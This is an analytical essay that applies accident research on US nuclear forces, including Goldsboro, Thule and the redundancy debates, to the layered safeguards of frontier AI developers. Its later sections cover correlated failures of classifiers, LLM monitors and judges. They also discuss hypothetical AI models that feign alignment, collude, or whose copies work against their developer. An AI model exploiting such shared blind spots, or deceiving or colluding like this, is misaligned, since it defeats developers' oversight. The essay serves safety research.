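# What Accident Research on US Nuclear Forces Can Teach Frontier AI Developers

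## What the research on nuclear forces found, and how it was done

Research on nuclear weapons accidents is a branch of the study of organizations. Researchers study why the military commands and laboratories that handled US nuclear weapons during the Cold War had so many accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and why they learned so little from them. The central work is *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who used declassified records to test two theories of accidents against each other. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them, while a group of researchers in California held that a well-designed organization can run such technologies for long periods with hardly any.

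Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, drew on both theories to build a framework for judging the risks of AI systems and of the larger systems around them. Sagan asked about the organization in charge of the hazard. For AI, that is mainly the frontier developers, the companies that train and deploy the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

### Who controlled the weapons

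Strategic Air Command (SAC), a part of the US Air Force from 1946 to 1992, ran the long-range bombers and the land-based intercontinental missiles. The Navy ran the missile submarines. Government laboratories designed the weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear parts, and Sandia designed most of the rest, including the devices meant to keep a bomb from going off in a fire or a crash. The laboratories answered to a civilian agency, at first the Atomic Energy Commission. The people who loaded, flew and guarded the weapons therefore worked for different organizations from the people who knew most about what might set one off.

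Fear of a surprise attack shaped how SAC operated. It kept a large share of its bombers armed and fuelled on the ground, ready to take off within minutes, and until 1968 it also kept some in the air with thermonuclear weapons on board. Missile crews stood ready to launch at short notice. A separate command, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), monitored the radars meant to warn of an attack. Sagan described what political leaders wanted from these forces as the "always/never dilemma", a phrase he took from the political scientist Peter Feaver. In the passage that Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan says the forces had to be able to destroy a huge range of Soviet targets at any time, even after absorbing a nuclear attack. They also had to avoid any serious weapon accident, accidental detonation or unauthorized use throughout those years.

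### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. *Book Review*, a course summary of his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, describes what happened. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from some seals and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves left shut after maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. Its indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut while about a third of the coolant drained away over 140 minutes.

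All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds. The operators then cut back the emergency flow of water, as they had been trained to do, and made things worse. Together, the failures melted more than half of the core. Perrow adds in *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, that three of the four had happened before and that the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone.

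In what Perrow calls a normal accident, or system accident, several small failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw. He calls these accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, so careful people cannot rule them out, though they may be very rare. They can happen only in a system that has two properties.

The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. Typical signs are parts that sit close together, components that serve several functions, feedback loops, and operators who have to infer the state of the process from instruments. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure spreads to the next part before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only spares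 are those the designers built in.

A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, because when it fails, everyone understands what is happening even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Perrow is concerned with systems that have both properties, and on his chart he places nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and military early warning among them.

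These systems are hard to manage because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and in a fixed order, and only the top of the organization can see the state of the whole. Complexity requires decentralized control, because only the people close to the work can make sense of an odd interaction between small faults, and they need the freedom to act on what they see. Perrow thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organization to be centralized and decentralized at the same time. Designers and managers tend to prefer central power, and he found that risky systems fairly consistently erred in that direction. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient. Where the possible catastrophe is large enough, he advises abandoning the technology,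 scaling it back sharply, or rebuilding it so that failures don't spread.

Perrow's theory covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as normal accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) says the same of Fukushima, where the power company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. There he uses "normal accident" to mean one that happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. If an AI company ignores a clear warning and then has an accident, that would therefore not be evidence for Perrow's theory, though it might be evidence for other things that Sagan found.

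### The high reliability school

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began with organizations that were highly prone to failure but had not failed, rather than with failures, according to *Organizing for Reliability*. Their project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. The group studied carriers, air traffic control and electric power, among others. The term "high reliability organization" comes from this work and means an organization that runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents.

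The school holds that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties", as Sagan puts it in a passage quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019). A good organization can thus be more rational than its members, whom the school does not assume to be especially rational. According to *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Portuguese lecture slides on Sagan's first chapter, the school also treats such organizations as rational and closed, meaning that they have formal structures and consistent goals and work hard to keep outsiders and outside events from disturbing those goals.

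Sagan drew four conditions for safety from this literature and answered each from the normal accidents side. Perrow's structural argument was not enough for these answers, so Sagan added two ideas from the study of organizations. The first is bounded rationality. Organizations have limited power to calculate and coordinate, so they follow routines and accept the first option that seems good enough. In the extreme version, the "garbage can" model, goals are inconsistent, nobody fully understands the technology, and people drift in and out of decisions. The second is group interest. Units within an organization compete for money, size and standing, and what suits a unit may not suit the whole. Perrow accepted both ideas as extensions of his theory. Bounded rationality and competing interests give another reason to expect accidents in complex and tightly coupled systems, and they make ordinary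 safety efforts less effective.

**Leaders who put safety first.** The first condition is that an organization's leaders want safety and say so consistently, because safety takes money and effort. Sagan replies that a large organization does not have one set of goals. He later restated his argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, noting that some senior people may make safety a high priority while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their own careers. A top leader's sincere commitment to safety therefore does not determine what people further down will do.

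Redundancy means using several safeguards against one danger, so that one can fail without harm. The reliability school sees it as a way to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. Sagan answers that each added safeguard also makes the system more complex and opaque, and can create a hidden way for several safeguards to fail at once. His main case is the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, Greenland. He also doubts that organizations add safeguards only where they help, because after an accident they need to be seen to do something, and a new backup system brings staff and budget to whichever unit runs it.

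**A trained and decentralized safety culture.** The third condition combines authority for the people closest to the danger, constant operation and training, and a strong shared culture of reliability. The school also uses this condition to resolve Perrow's dilemma. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarize it, operators make the decisions, and common goals and culture keep those decisions consistent. The normal accidents side replies that nobody can train for an interaction nobody has imagined, and that some scenarios are too dangerous or too politically awkward to rehearse. It also argues that the intense discipline of military life, which might produce the shared culture, conflicts with democratic values if civilian organizations copy it. Sagan adds that a strong culture leads members to worry too much about the organization's reputation, discount outsiders and internal dissenters, and, at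 worst, cover things up.

**Learning from trial and error.** Under the fourth condition, the organization learns from mistakes and near misses, and uses simulation for mistakes that are too dangerous to make. Sagan replies that the politics of blame impedes this learning. The causes of an accident are often uncertain, so leaders have room to blame a low-ranking operator. Doing so clears them, and dismissing an operator costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this and avoid reporting incidents when they can, which leaves the organization with an incomplete record to learn from.

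The third and fourth replies seem to me the strongest of the set

, because neither depends on how one classifies the technology. An organization needs no tightly coupled machinery to punish the bearer of bad news.

### How Sagan tested the two theories

Sagan chose nuclear forces as a hard case for Perrow, because if the reliability school was right anywhere, it should have been right there. *Origens dos acidentes* gives his reasons. There had never been an accidental nuclear war or detonation. The country's top leaders gave high priority to preventing accidental war, and SAC could afford backups and training. Its members lived apart from civilian society, under strict discipline and after intense socialization, which roughly meets the third condition. Secrecy also made the forces look more reliable by hiding failures.

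Sagan studied the history of each case in detail, asking whether the four conditions were present and whether they had made the operation safer. He also looked for situations where the two theories led to opposite predictions. Where Perrow's theory implied danger at a particular time and place, Sagan searched the records of that operation for safety problems that nobody had reported publicly. This is a better test than collecting alarming stories, because the historian has to use the theory to predict where problems occurred before finding them.

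Judging by the book's table of contents, four chapters present the cases. Two cover the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one on weapons safety and one on intelligence and warning. Another covers the Thule accident, and the fourth, "Learning by Trial and Terror", is about learning.

Three incidents from the missile crisis, which Sagan retells in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, show the kind of thing he found:

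- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific, on a test that it had scheduled before the crisis. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know of the warheads and misread the launch.
- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own, a serious breach of the safety rules. When investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not find out.
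- On October 28, NORAD received word that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Only when no explosion followed did officers discover that a radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack.

None of these led to a change in the relevant procedures. In each case higher authorities either did not hear of the problem or did not recognize it as one, and US commands repeated many of the same operations eleven years later, in the alert of October 1973 during the Arab-Israeli war. Any large organization will make odd mistakes in a crisis, but the reliability school expects a good one to correct them, so the repetition is more damaging to that school's view than the original mistakes.

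Sagan concluded that the normal accidents view explained the record better, and that there are limits to how safe any organization can make such a system. He did not think that SAC was incompetent. He wrote that the military had performed worse than the public knew, but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", given that political leaders had asked it for the impossible. People who cite the book for its near misses can easily overlook this concession, which allows that some of SAC's safety measures may have worked. The two schools have continued to dispute what the near misses prove.

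### What a frontier AI developer does

Four activities matter for a comparison. The first is training, in which a developer runs a very large computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it predicts text well, then trains it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and the developer's own staff only partly understand it. The second is evaluation, in which staff and outside testers probe the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards.

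The third activity is release. A developer can offer the model through a chat product or an interface for other companies' software, or publish the model itself, which it cannot undo. The fourth is internal use. Developers use their models inside the company as AI agents, which are systems that take actions with tools over many steps with little or no human direction. These agents write code and run experiments, so an accident can happen before any customer has seen the model.

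SAC operated weapons that the laboratories had designed, whereas a frontier developer designs, tests and operates its own models. Having one company do all three ought to help knowledge reach the people who need it, but it also makes the same executives responsible for both the release date and the test results.

### When a finding carries over

Perrow's chart is not reliable enough to determine whether AI development is complex and tightly coupled. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow defines these two properties vaguely and then assigns them to whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. He classes space missions as complex and tightly coupled, the dangerous combination, yet spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic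 control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the degree of coupling partly from how often a system had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

Leveson and colleagues still accept his basic point that complex designs hide errors which nobody can fully analyze or test for in advance. What they reject is the step from the name of an industry to a prediction about its accidents. The same caution applies to AI, where one company may isolate its agents carefully and another may not. It applies as well to the tempting argument that companies under commercial pressure must do worse than a disciplined military. A useful comparison has to work with mechanisms, and it comes down to three questions:

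1. What mechanism produced the finding in the nuclear forces?
2. Is that mechanism present in AI companies?
3. Does anything in those companies offset it?

The false warning about Tampa shows how the test works. The mechanism was a test signal sent through a channel that also carried real warnings, to officers who could not tell the two apart. The same mechanism exists at an AI developer that tests agents on machines with a path to live systems. People there can mistake a test for a real event, and an agent may also treat a real system as part of the exercise. This risk may be offset because it is fairly easy in software to isolate a test environment and log everything that happens inside it. Whether the finding carries over to a given company then depends on whether anyone there has checked that the test environment is isolated.

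## Redundant safeguards that fail together

The high reliability school's case for redundancy rests on multiplying failure probabilities. If three safeguards against the same danger each fail 1 time in 100, and they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule for the protective layers around an AI system, and argues that everyone recommends layers but nobody calculates how much protection each one adds.

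Safeguards that share a cause of failure are worth much less. According to Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, reliability engineers usually handle this with a number called the beta factor. Written β, it is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause which defeats the other safeguards too. If n safeguards each fail with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is roughly:

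βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

If a tenth of failures in the earlier example of three safeguards with q = 0.01 have a shared cause, then β = 0.1. The shared part of the sum is 0.001 and the independent part is less than 0.000001, so the total is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the figure for independent safeguards. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely help, because it shrinks only the independent part. Even if just 1 failure in 10,000 had a shared cause, the risk would be about double the figure for independent safeguards.

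The formula assumes that the safeguards are equally reliable and that a shared cause always defeats all of them. A real shared cause may defeat only two of three safeguards, in which case the formula overstates the danger. Estimating β is a bigger difficulty. Engineers can estimate it from past joint failures if there are plenty of them, but for a rare catastrophe there are few or none. A designer who has never thought of the shared cause will in effect set β to zero.

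### Goldsboro, 1961

In the late 1950s the US military began to deploy "sealed-pit" weapons, which held their nuclear material permanently inside the bomb. Earlier designs kept it outside until the crew armed the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 1958 that the risk of an accidental detonation was a "negligible factor", because a weapon would explode only if "four separate control mechanisms" operated. An officer who briefed President Eisenhower that year said the probability "approaches zero". Both statements appear in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a research organization at George Washington University.

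On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two 4-megaton Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from it. Sandia's engineers analyzed the bombs, which had behaved differently, in two reports that February. The National Security Archive (2022) later published the reports with far more detail than earlier releases had contained.

Weapon 1 came closest to exploding. Safing pins prevented the start of the generator that supplied the bomb's electric power. In a real attack, lanyards would pull these pins out, but here the break-up of the aircraft did. The bomb then went through its normal sequence. Its parachute opened, its thermal battery and several other devices came on, and it landed essentially intact. The Arm/Safe switch was on "safe", and Sandia's engineers concluded that this setting prevented a detonation.

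Weapon 2 was not close to detonation. It fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. Its Arm/Safe switch had also been on "safe", but the crash turned the switch's indicator drum to "armed". The impact also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to explode.

The bomb that completed every step was not the one found with its switch on "armed", though it is easy to merge the two into a single, more frightening story. The National Security Archive first thought Weapon 2 was the closer call, and corrected the error after hearing from Eric Schlosser, who wrote a well-known book on nuclear accidents. According to a popular account on the History News Network, the forces of the break-up pulled the cord that a crew member would use to release the bombs. According to Sandia's analysis, the lanyards removed the safing pins, which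 is a step in arming a bomb.

Parker Jones, a safety official at Sandia, later counted three of the four safety devices on the bomb as having failed, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013). "Failed" is slightly misleading, because the devices did what they were built to do when someone drops a bomb on purpose. The designers had treated a pulled pin and a fall under a parachute as signs of a deliberate attack, but an aircraft breaking up in the air could produce the same signs in quick succession. Nobody could have found this risk by multiplying the chances that each device would malfunction on its own.

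One safeguard did hold, which is a fair argument for installing several. The switch held because it depended on a decision by the crew, which the break-up did not supply. But Weapon 2 showed that a crash could turn the same kind of switch to "armed", so the last safeguard was also exposed to the accident. Safety experts wanted another switch for SAC's bombers, mounted separately in the cockpit, that would require a second crew member to confirm the intent to release a bomb. This would add a different kind of safeguard, so it would reduce β as well as raise n.

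In the late 1960s a review of safety policy set a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of accidental detonation, for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. The limit covered both ordinary handling and "abnormal environments" such as a fire or a crash. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not predict, for any weapon in the stockpile, how likely certain abnormal environments were to set it off, so the military had no way to show that a weapon met the limit.

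### Thule, 1968

SAC kept a B-52 over the missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, around the clock. If the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it.

The arrangement proved useful at least once. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, on the night of November 24, 1961, SAC lost every communication link to NORAD and the early warning stations, including links over supposedly independent routes. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, could think of only two explanations, either enemy action or a coincidental failure of all the systems at once. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. Headquarters then reached a B-52 near Thule by radio, and the B-52 contacted the station. Power's reasoning follows from a belief that the safeguards were independent. Someone who believes this will think it very unlikely that all the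 routes failed by accident, and will be more inclined to suspect an attack.

In January 1968 a B-52 on this kind of patrol crashed on the sea ice near the base. One crew member died, and the four hydrogen bombs on board broke up and scattered radioactive debris. Had the aircraft hit the station, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, as it would have expected in a surprise attack. An accidental nuclear explosion would have looked even more like an attack. Wentworth reports that a friend who worked at the base remembered the bomber narrowly missing the building where the cable came ashore for the Bomb Alarm, a system for reporting nuclear explosions. This second-hand memory is weak evidence, but Sagan's point does not depend on it.

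At Goldsboro an outside event defeated several safeguards, whereas at Thule the backup itself could have destroyed what it was there to check. That loss would have looked like confirmation of an attack, so the backup created a route to a false warning that would not otherwise have existed.

The danger at Thule remained hypothetical. The crash did not damage the station, and if it had, other evidence might have reassured headquarters. The bomber patrol had also helped in 1961, so its net effect on safety isn't obvious. But the case shows that a backup can create a new path to disaster, and planners have to weigh that risk against the safety the backup adds. The United States ended the airborne alert the day after the crash, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

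### More guards, less security?

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure through three mechanisms: common-cause failure (he calls it "common-mode error"), social shirking and overcompensation.

Common-cause failure includes faults that the extra component brings with it. In Sagan's example, as Ghaffarzadegan reports it, a second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring the whole plane down. Similarly, an extra guard could be an insider who helps the attackers. Suppose that each guard has a 0.5% chance of being disloyal, independently of the rest. The chance that a force of n guards contains at least one disloyal member is then 1 − 0.995^n, which is about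 2.5% for 5 guards and 9.5% for 20. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that events which are unlikely on any given day become likely over time, and that each of the US military services has had a spy, a dangerous leaker or a terrorist in its ranks.

Social shirking means that people do less when they believe that others will do the job. The psychologist Don Norman gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a short commentary on Sagan's paper. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had helped review the craft. Norman suspects that they missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them. The crash is consistent with that, but it can't show that a smaller group would have caught the mistake.

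Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard is in place. Norman gives the example of a driver who goes faster with a seat belt on. A possible nuclear case is from 1958, when the Joint Chiefs gave assurances that the risk of detonation was negligible while SAC was planning routine flights with sealed-pit weapons on board. The records do not show whether SAC would have made fewer of these flights if the estimated risk had been higher.

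Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He accepted that guards affect each other's performance and added to Sagan's list. A plant that expands its force quickly may overwork its existing guards, do less thorough background checks or hold down pay, and interviews suggested that some US plants were doing these things. But he also argued that more guards could make each one more effective. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so a stronger force might be more willing to fight. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone at a point where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. And if three attackers face five guards, one traitor among the guards is a serious problem, but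 one among 20 should make little difference.

This last argument weakens the insider calculation considerably. The 9.5% is the chance that a disloyal guard is present. The chance that security fails also depends on how much one disloyal guard can do, which may decrease as the force grows.

Bunn also questioned how Sagan modelled shirking. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are therefore 60% effective each, three are 45% effective, and six are 0% effective. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The strength of the force then rises well above the peak in Sagan's model and eventually declines, but never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there over the range of sizes that matter. Nobody had published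 data that could show which model was more accurate. Bunn proposed collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's defences, but noted that guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms with a computer simulation. In the model, as described in an earlier version of the paper, officials hire guards when they see that security is below the level they want. They notice changes in security only after a delay, and a budget limits how many guards they can pay. When the model includes none of Sagan's mechanisms, hiring guards raises security to the desired level.

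Ghaffarzadegan then added infiltration to the model. The number of infiltrators depends on the size of the guard force and the chance of infiltration, which rises when the force outgrows the organization's ability to supervise it. With this change, security improved at first but fell before reaching the target. Officials responded by hiring more guards, which made infiltration worse, and they stopped only when they reached the budget limit.

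The simulation results supported two of Sagan's hypotheses. Common-cause failure made the system backfire, and shirking made it inefficient and worsened the common-cause problem. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system in a state where common-cause failure could easily cause one. The simulation shows only that a backfire follows from its assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. An organization that expanded supervision along with the guard force might avoid a backfire.

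Ghaffarzadegan cites other specialists who had doubts. Yellman thought that Sagan overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis questioned whether extra guards count as redundancy at all, because a single guard cannot necessarily do the whole job, as a backup component is supposed to. Carroll argued that the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes people feel safe.

### The layers around an AI model

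Frontier AI developers also protect their systems in layers. They train a model to behave safely and refuse dangerous requests. Separate models called classifiers screen what users send and what the model returns. Monitors, often language models themselves, watch what an AI agent does, and containment limits which systems the agent can reach. This approach is known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse.

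Leonard Dung and Florian Mai also apply the arithmetic to AI safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 1 time in 10 and their failures are independent, all ten would fail at the same time in 1 case in ten billion. If they always failed together, the figure would be 1 in 10, the same as for a single technique.

Several shared causes could make AI safeguards fail together. A developer may build the classifier and the monitor from the same base model as the system they guard, train them on similar data, and test all of them with the same methods. A testing contractor that several developers use could repeat the same mistake at more than one company. Researchers have begun to measure whether such overlaps matter in practice.

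### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. Their two largest data sets were public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

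Models from the same company agreed more with each other, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern holds, a developer that picks the most accurate model available as a monitor may get one whose errors resemble those of the model it monitors.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the rate at which one model errs when another does. The baseline also makes the case for correlation look stronger than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who took the same test separately would probably also agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong. For safeguards, the important measure is how often one layer misses a danger that another layer has also missed.

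Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied oversight somewhat more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They built a measure of similarity between models that corrects for accuracy, since two very good models will agree on most questions by being right. It takes the agreement observed between two models, subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divides by the largest possible excess. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They found that mistakes were more similar among more capable models.

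Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%. The bias therefore applies when a developer relies on one model to check another. The researchers say they found a correlation but did not establish a cause. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from acting as an agent, and the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

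Using several models helps, but less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a preprint by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five of the programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed.

### Do methods of training share weaknesses?

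Dung and Mai looked at an earlier layer, the methods for making a model safe. They took seven methods and seven conditions under which a method might fail, and worked out by argument which conditions would defeat which methods. The conditions include a model only pretending to share its developers' aims, a sudden jump in ability, and a model behaving well in training but dangerously in situations that training did not cover.

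Three of the seven methods are cheap and fit the way companies already build models. One trains the model on human ratings, one trains it on ratings by another AI, and one has a weaker model supervise a stronger one. These three share almost all of their weaknesses. The methods that share fewer weaknesses with them tend to be expensive or untried. Six of the seven methods are vulnerable to dangerous generalization from training.

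Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the cheap methods carries high risk, and that researchers should often prefer a method with different weaknesses to one that fails less often. This advice follows from the beta factor. The table behind their conclusions consists of reasoned guesses, which they describe as exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and containment. A developer that combines training with good containment might therefore have more varied safeguards than the table suggests.

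### What two layers are worth

Yang's October 2026 preprint comes closest to a direct test. He studied gates, which approve or block each action an AI agent proposes. One gate was a fixed set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The others were language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, plus one from DeepSeek for comparison. He ran them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should block.

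Two of the Anthropic judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, they would both have missed 1.1% of them. Instead, they both missed 5.2%, or 29 of the 560. When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. That makes β in the formula at the start of this section a little under a half, compared with a tenth in the worked example.

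Pairing a judge with the set of rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, more than either judge alone. The rules and one of those judges together missed 7 (1.3%), almost exactly what would be expected if their misses were independent.

Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate. He divides the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, so two fully independent layers score 2. Under his stricter way of counting, pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4, and the rules with one judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09. Choosing judges from different companies recovered little independence, as pairs that included the DeepSeek model scored about the same as pairs from a single company.

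A gate's own accuracy was a poor guide to its value in a group. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. The original rules had already caught some of the dangers that a panel of three judges let through, but the added rules caught no more of them. A team that reports each safeguard's score separately could therefore report steady improvement while the overall system became no safer.

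Yang detected no connection between the rules' errors and the judges' errors, but he says this does not prove that they are independent. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set from outside the domain they were written for, so they would be a weak safeguard there even if they were independent. Nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the gates, so the results provide little evidence about how they would perform against a determined attacker. Yang also could not determine why the judges fail together. Depending on the method, between about a third and three fifths of the excess in joint failures came from some cases being harder than others.

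### Which mechanisms carry over

There is evidence that common-cause failure also affects AI developers' safeguards. Several teams using different methods found that language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, and Yang found this effect in the kind of check that a developer might put around an agent. The finding applies most strongly where one language model checks another. It applies less strongly to safeguards that combine language models with fixed rules or strict containment, which is the best objection to applying Sagan's argument to a whole company. None of these studies measured the complete set of safeguards that a frontier developer uses. But a developer can run all its layers on the same cases, thousands of times if necessary, and count how often they fail together. SAC could not run such tests with bomber crashes.

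The insider problem changes when the guards are AI models. A larger force of human guards is more likely to include a traitor but also more likely to stop him, because the guards are separate people. Twenty copies of one model are closer to a single guard. If there is a 0.5% chance that the model would work against its developer, the chance that at least one copy would do so is still about 0.5%, compared with 9.5% for twenty independent guards with the same individual risk. But if one copy did, all twenty might. Bunn's two-person rule is of little use when both people have the same loyalties. Dung and Mai include collusion between AI systems among their seven conditions for failure, though as a hypothesis. So far, this part of the comparison rests on reasoning and not on a measured rate.

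Social shirking could plausibly affect the people who build and review layers of AI safeguards, though not the classifiers themselves. In Yang's data, one judge's miss rate depends on a human reviewer, because the judge passed 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to review instead of blocking them. The rate is 1.4%, the lowest in the group, if the reviewer catches all 47, and 9.8% if the reviewer catches none. Yang had no data on reviewers, and none of these studies measured whether people check less carefully when they know that several AI systems have already looked.

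Capability thresholds give a more specific reason to think overcompensation is plausible, because they let a developer go ahead with a more dangerous model if it has better safeguards. That rule is sensible if the safeguards are as strong as the company believes. But a company that multiplied the failure rates of its layers as if they were independent would go further than its real protection allowed, without breaking any of its own rules. Nobody has yet shown a developer making that mistake. An outsider could look for it in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, by checking whether the company measured the joint failure rate or calculated it by multiplication.

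## Secrecy that keeps an organization from learning

Safeguards improve only if the people who design them learn how they fail. In the US nuclear forces, this information often didn't reach the designers, and official secrecy was only one of the reasons. Officials classify information because an enemy could use it. People also hide failures that would embarrass them or their organization. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the *Challenger* disaster, described a less obvious obstacle that she called structural secrecy. Division of labour and hierarchy can keep safety information from those who need it, without anyone intending it.

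The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Declassifying documents won't help if nobody thought to forward a report. If an official would rather not know about a problem, better filing won't help either.

A history of weapons safety by a retired Sandia engineer shows how classification can hinder learning. Stevens (2001) wrote *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (S2C stands for safety, security and use control) for wide circulation among weapons specialists. Reviewers found that its level of detail required a higher classification, so he prepared a pared-down version. He recommended the classified version to readers with access because it gave the outcomes of "certain contentious but classified events". The Department of Energy then raised the classification of the pared-down version too, according to the National Security Archive, which requested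 the history in 2014 and published a redacted copy in 2022. As a result, specialists had the most difficulty reading about the most contentious events, which they could probably have learned most from.

Concealment to protect a reputation is harder to prove because it depends on motive. The best candidate among the episodes Stevens recounts involves the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile that B-52 bombers carried on alert. In the 1980s senior officials at the Pentagon and the Energy Department took what the history calls "evasive actions" to avoid questions about its safety. Information began to come out in 1989 and 1990, after Senator John Glenn took an interest, Sandia's directors testified before Congress and the *Washington Post* exposed the problem. By the end of 1990 the Secretary of Defense had permanently banned loading these missiles on alert bombers in peacetime.

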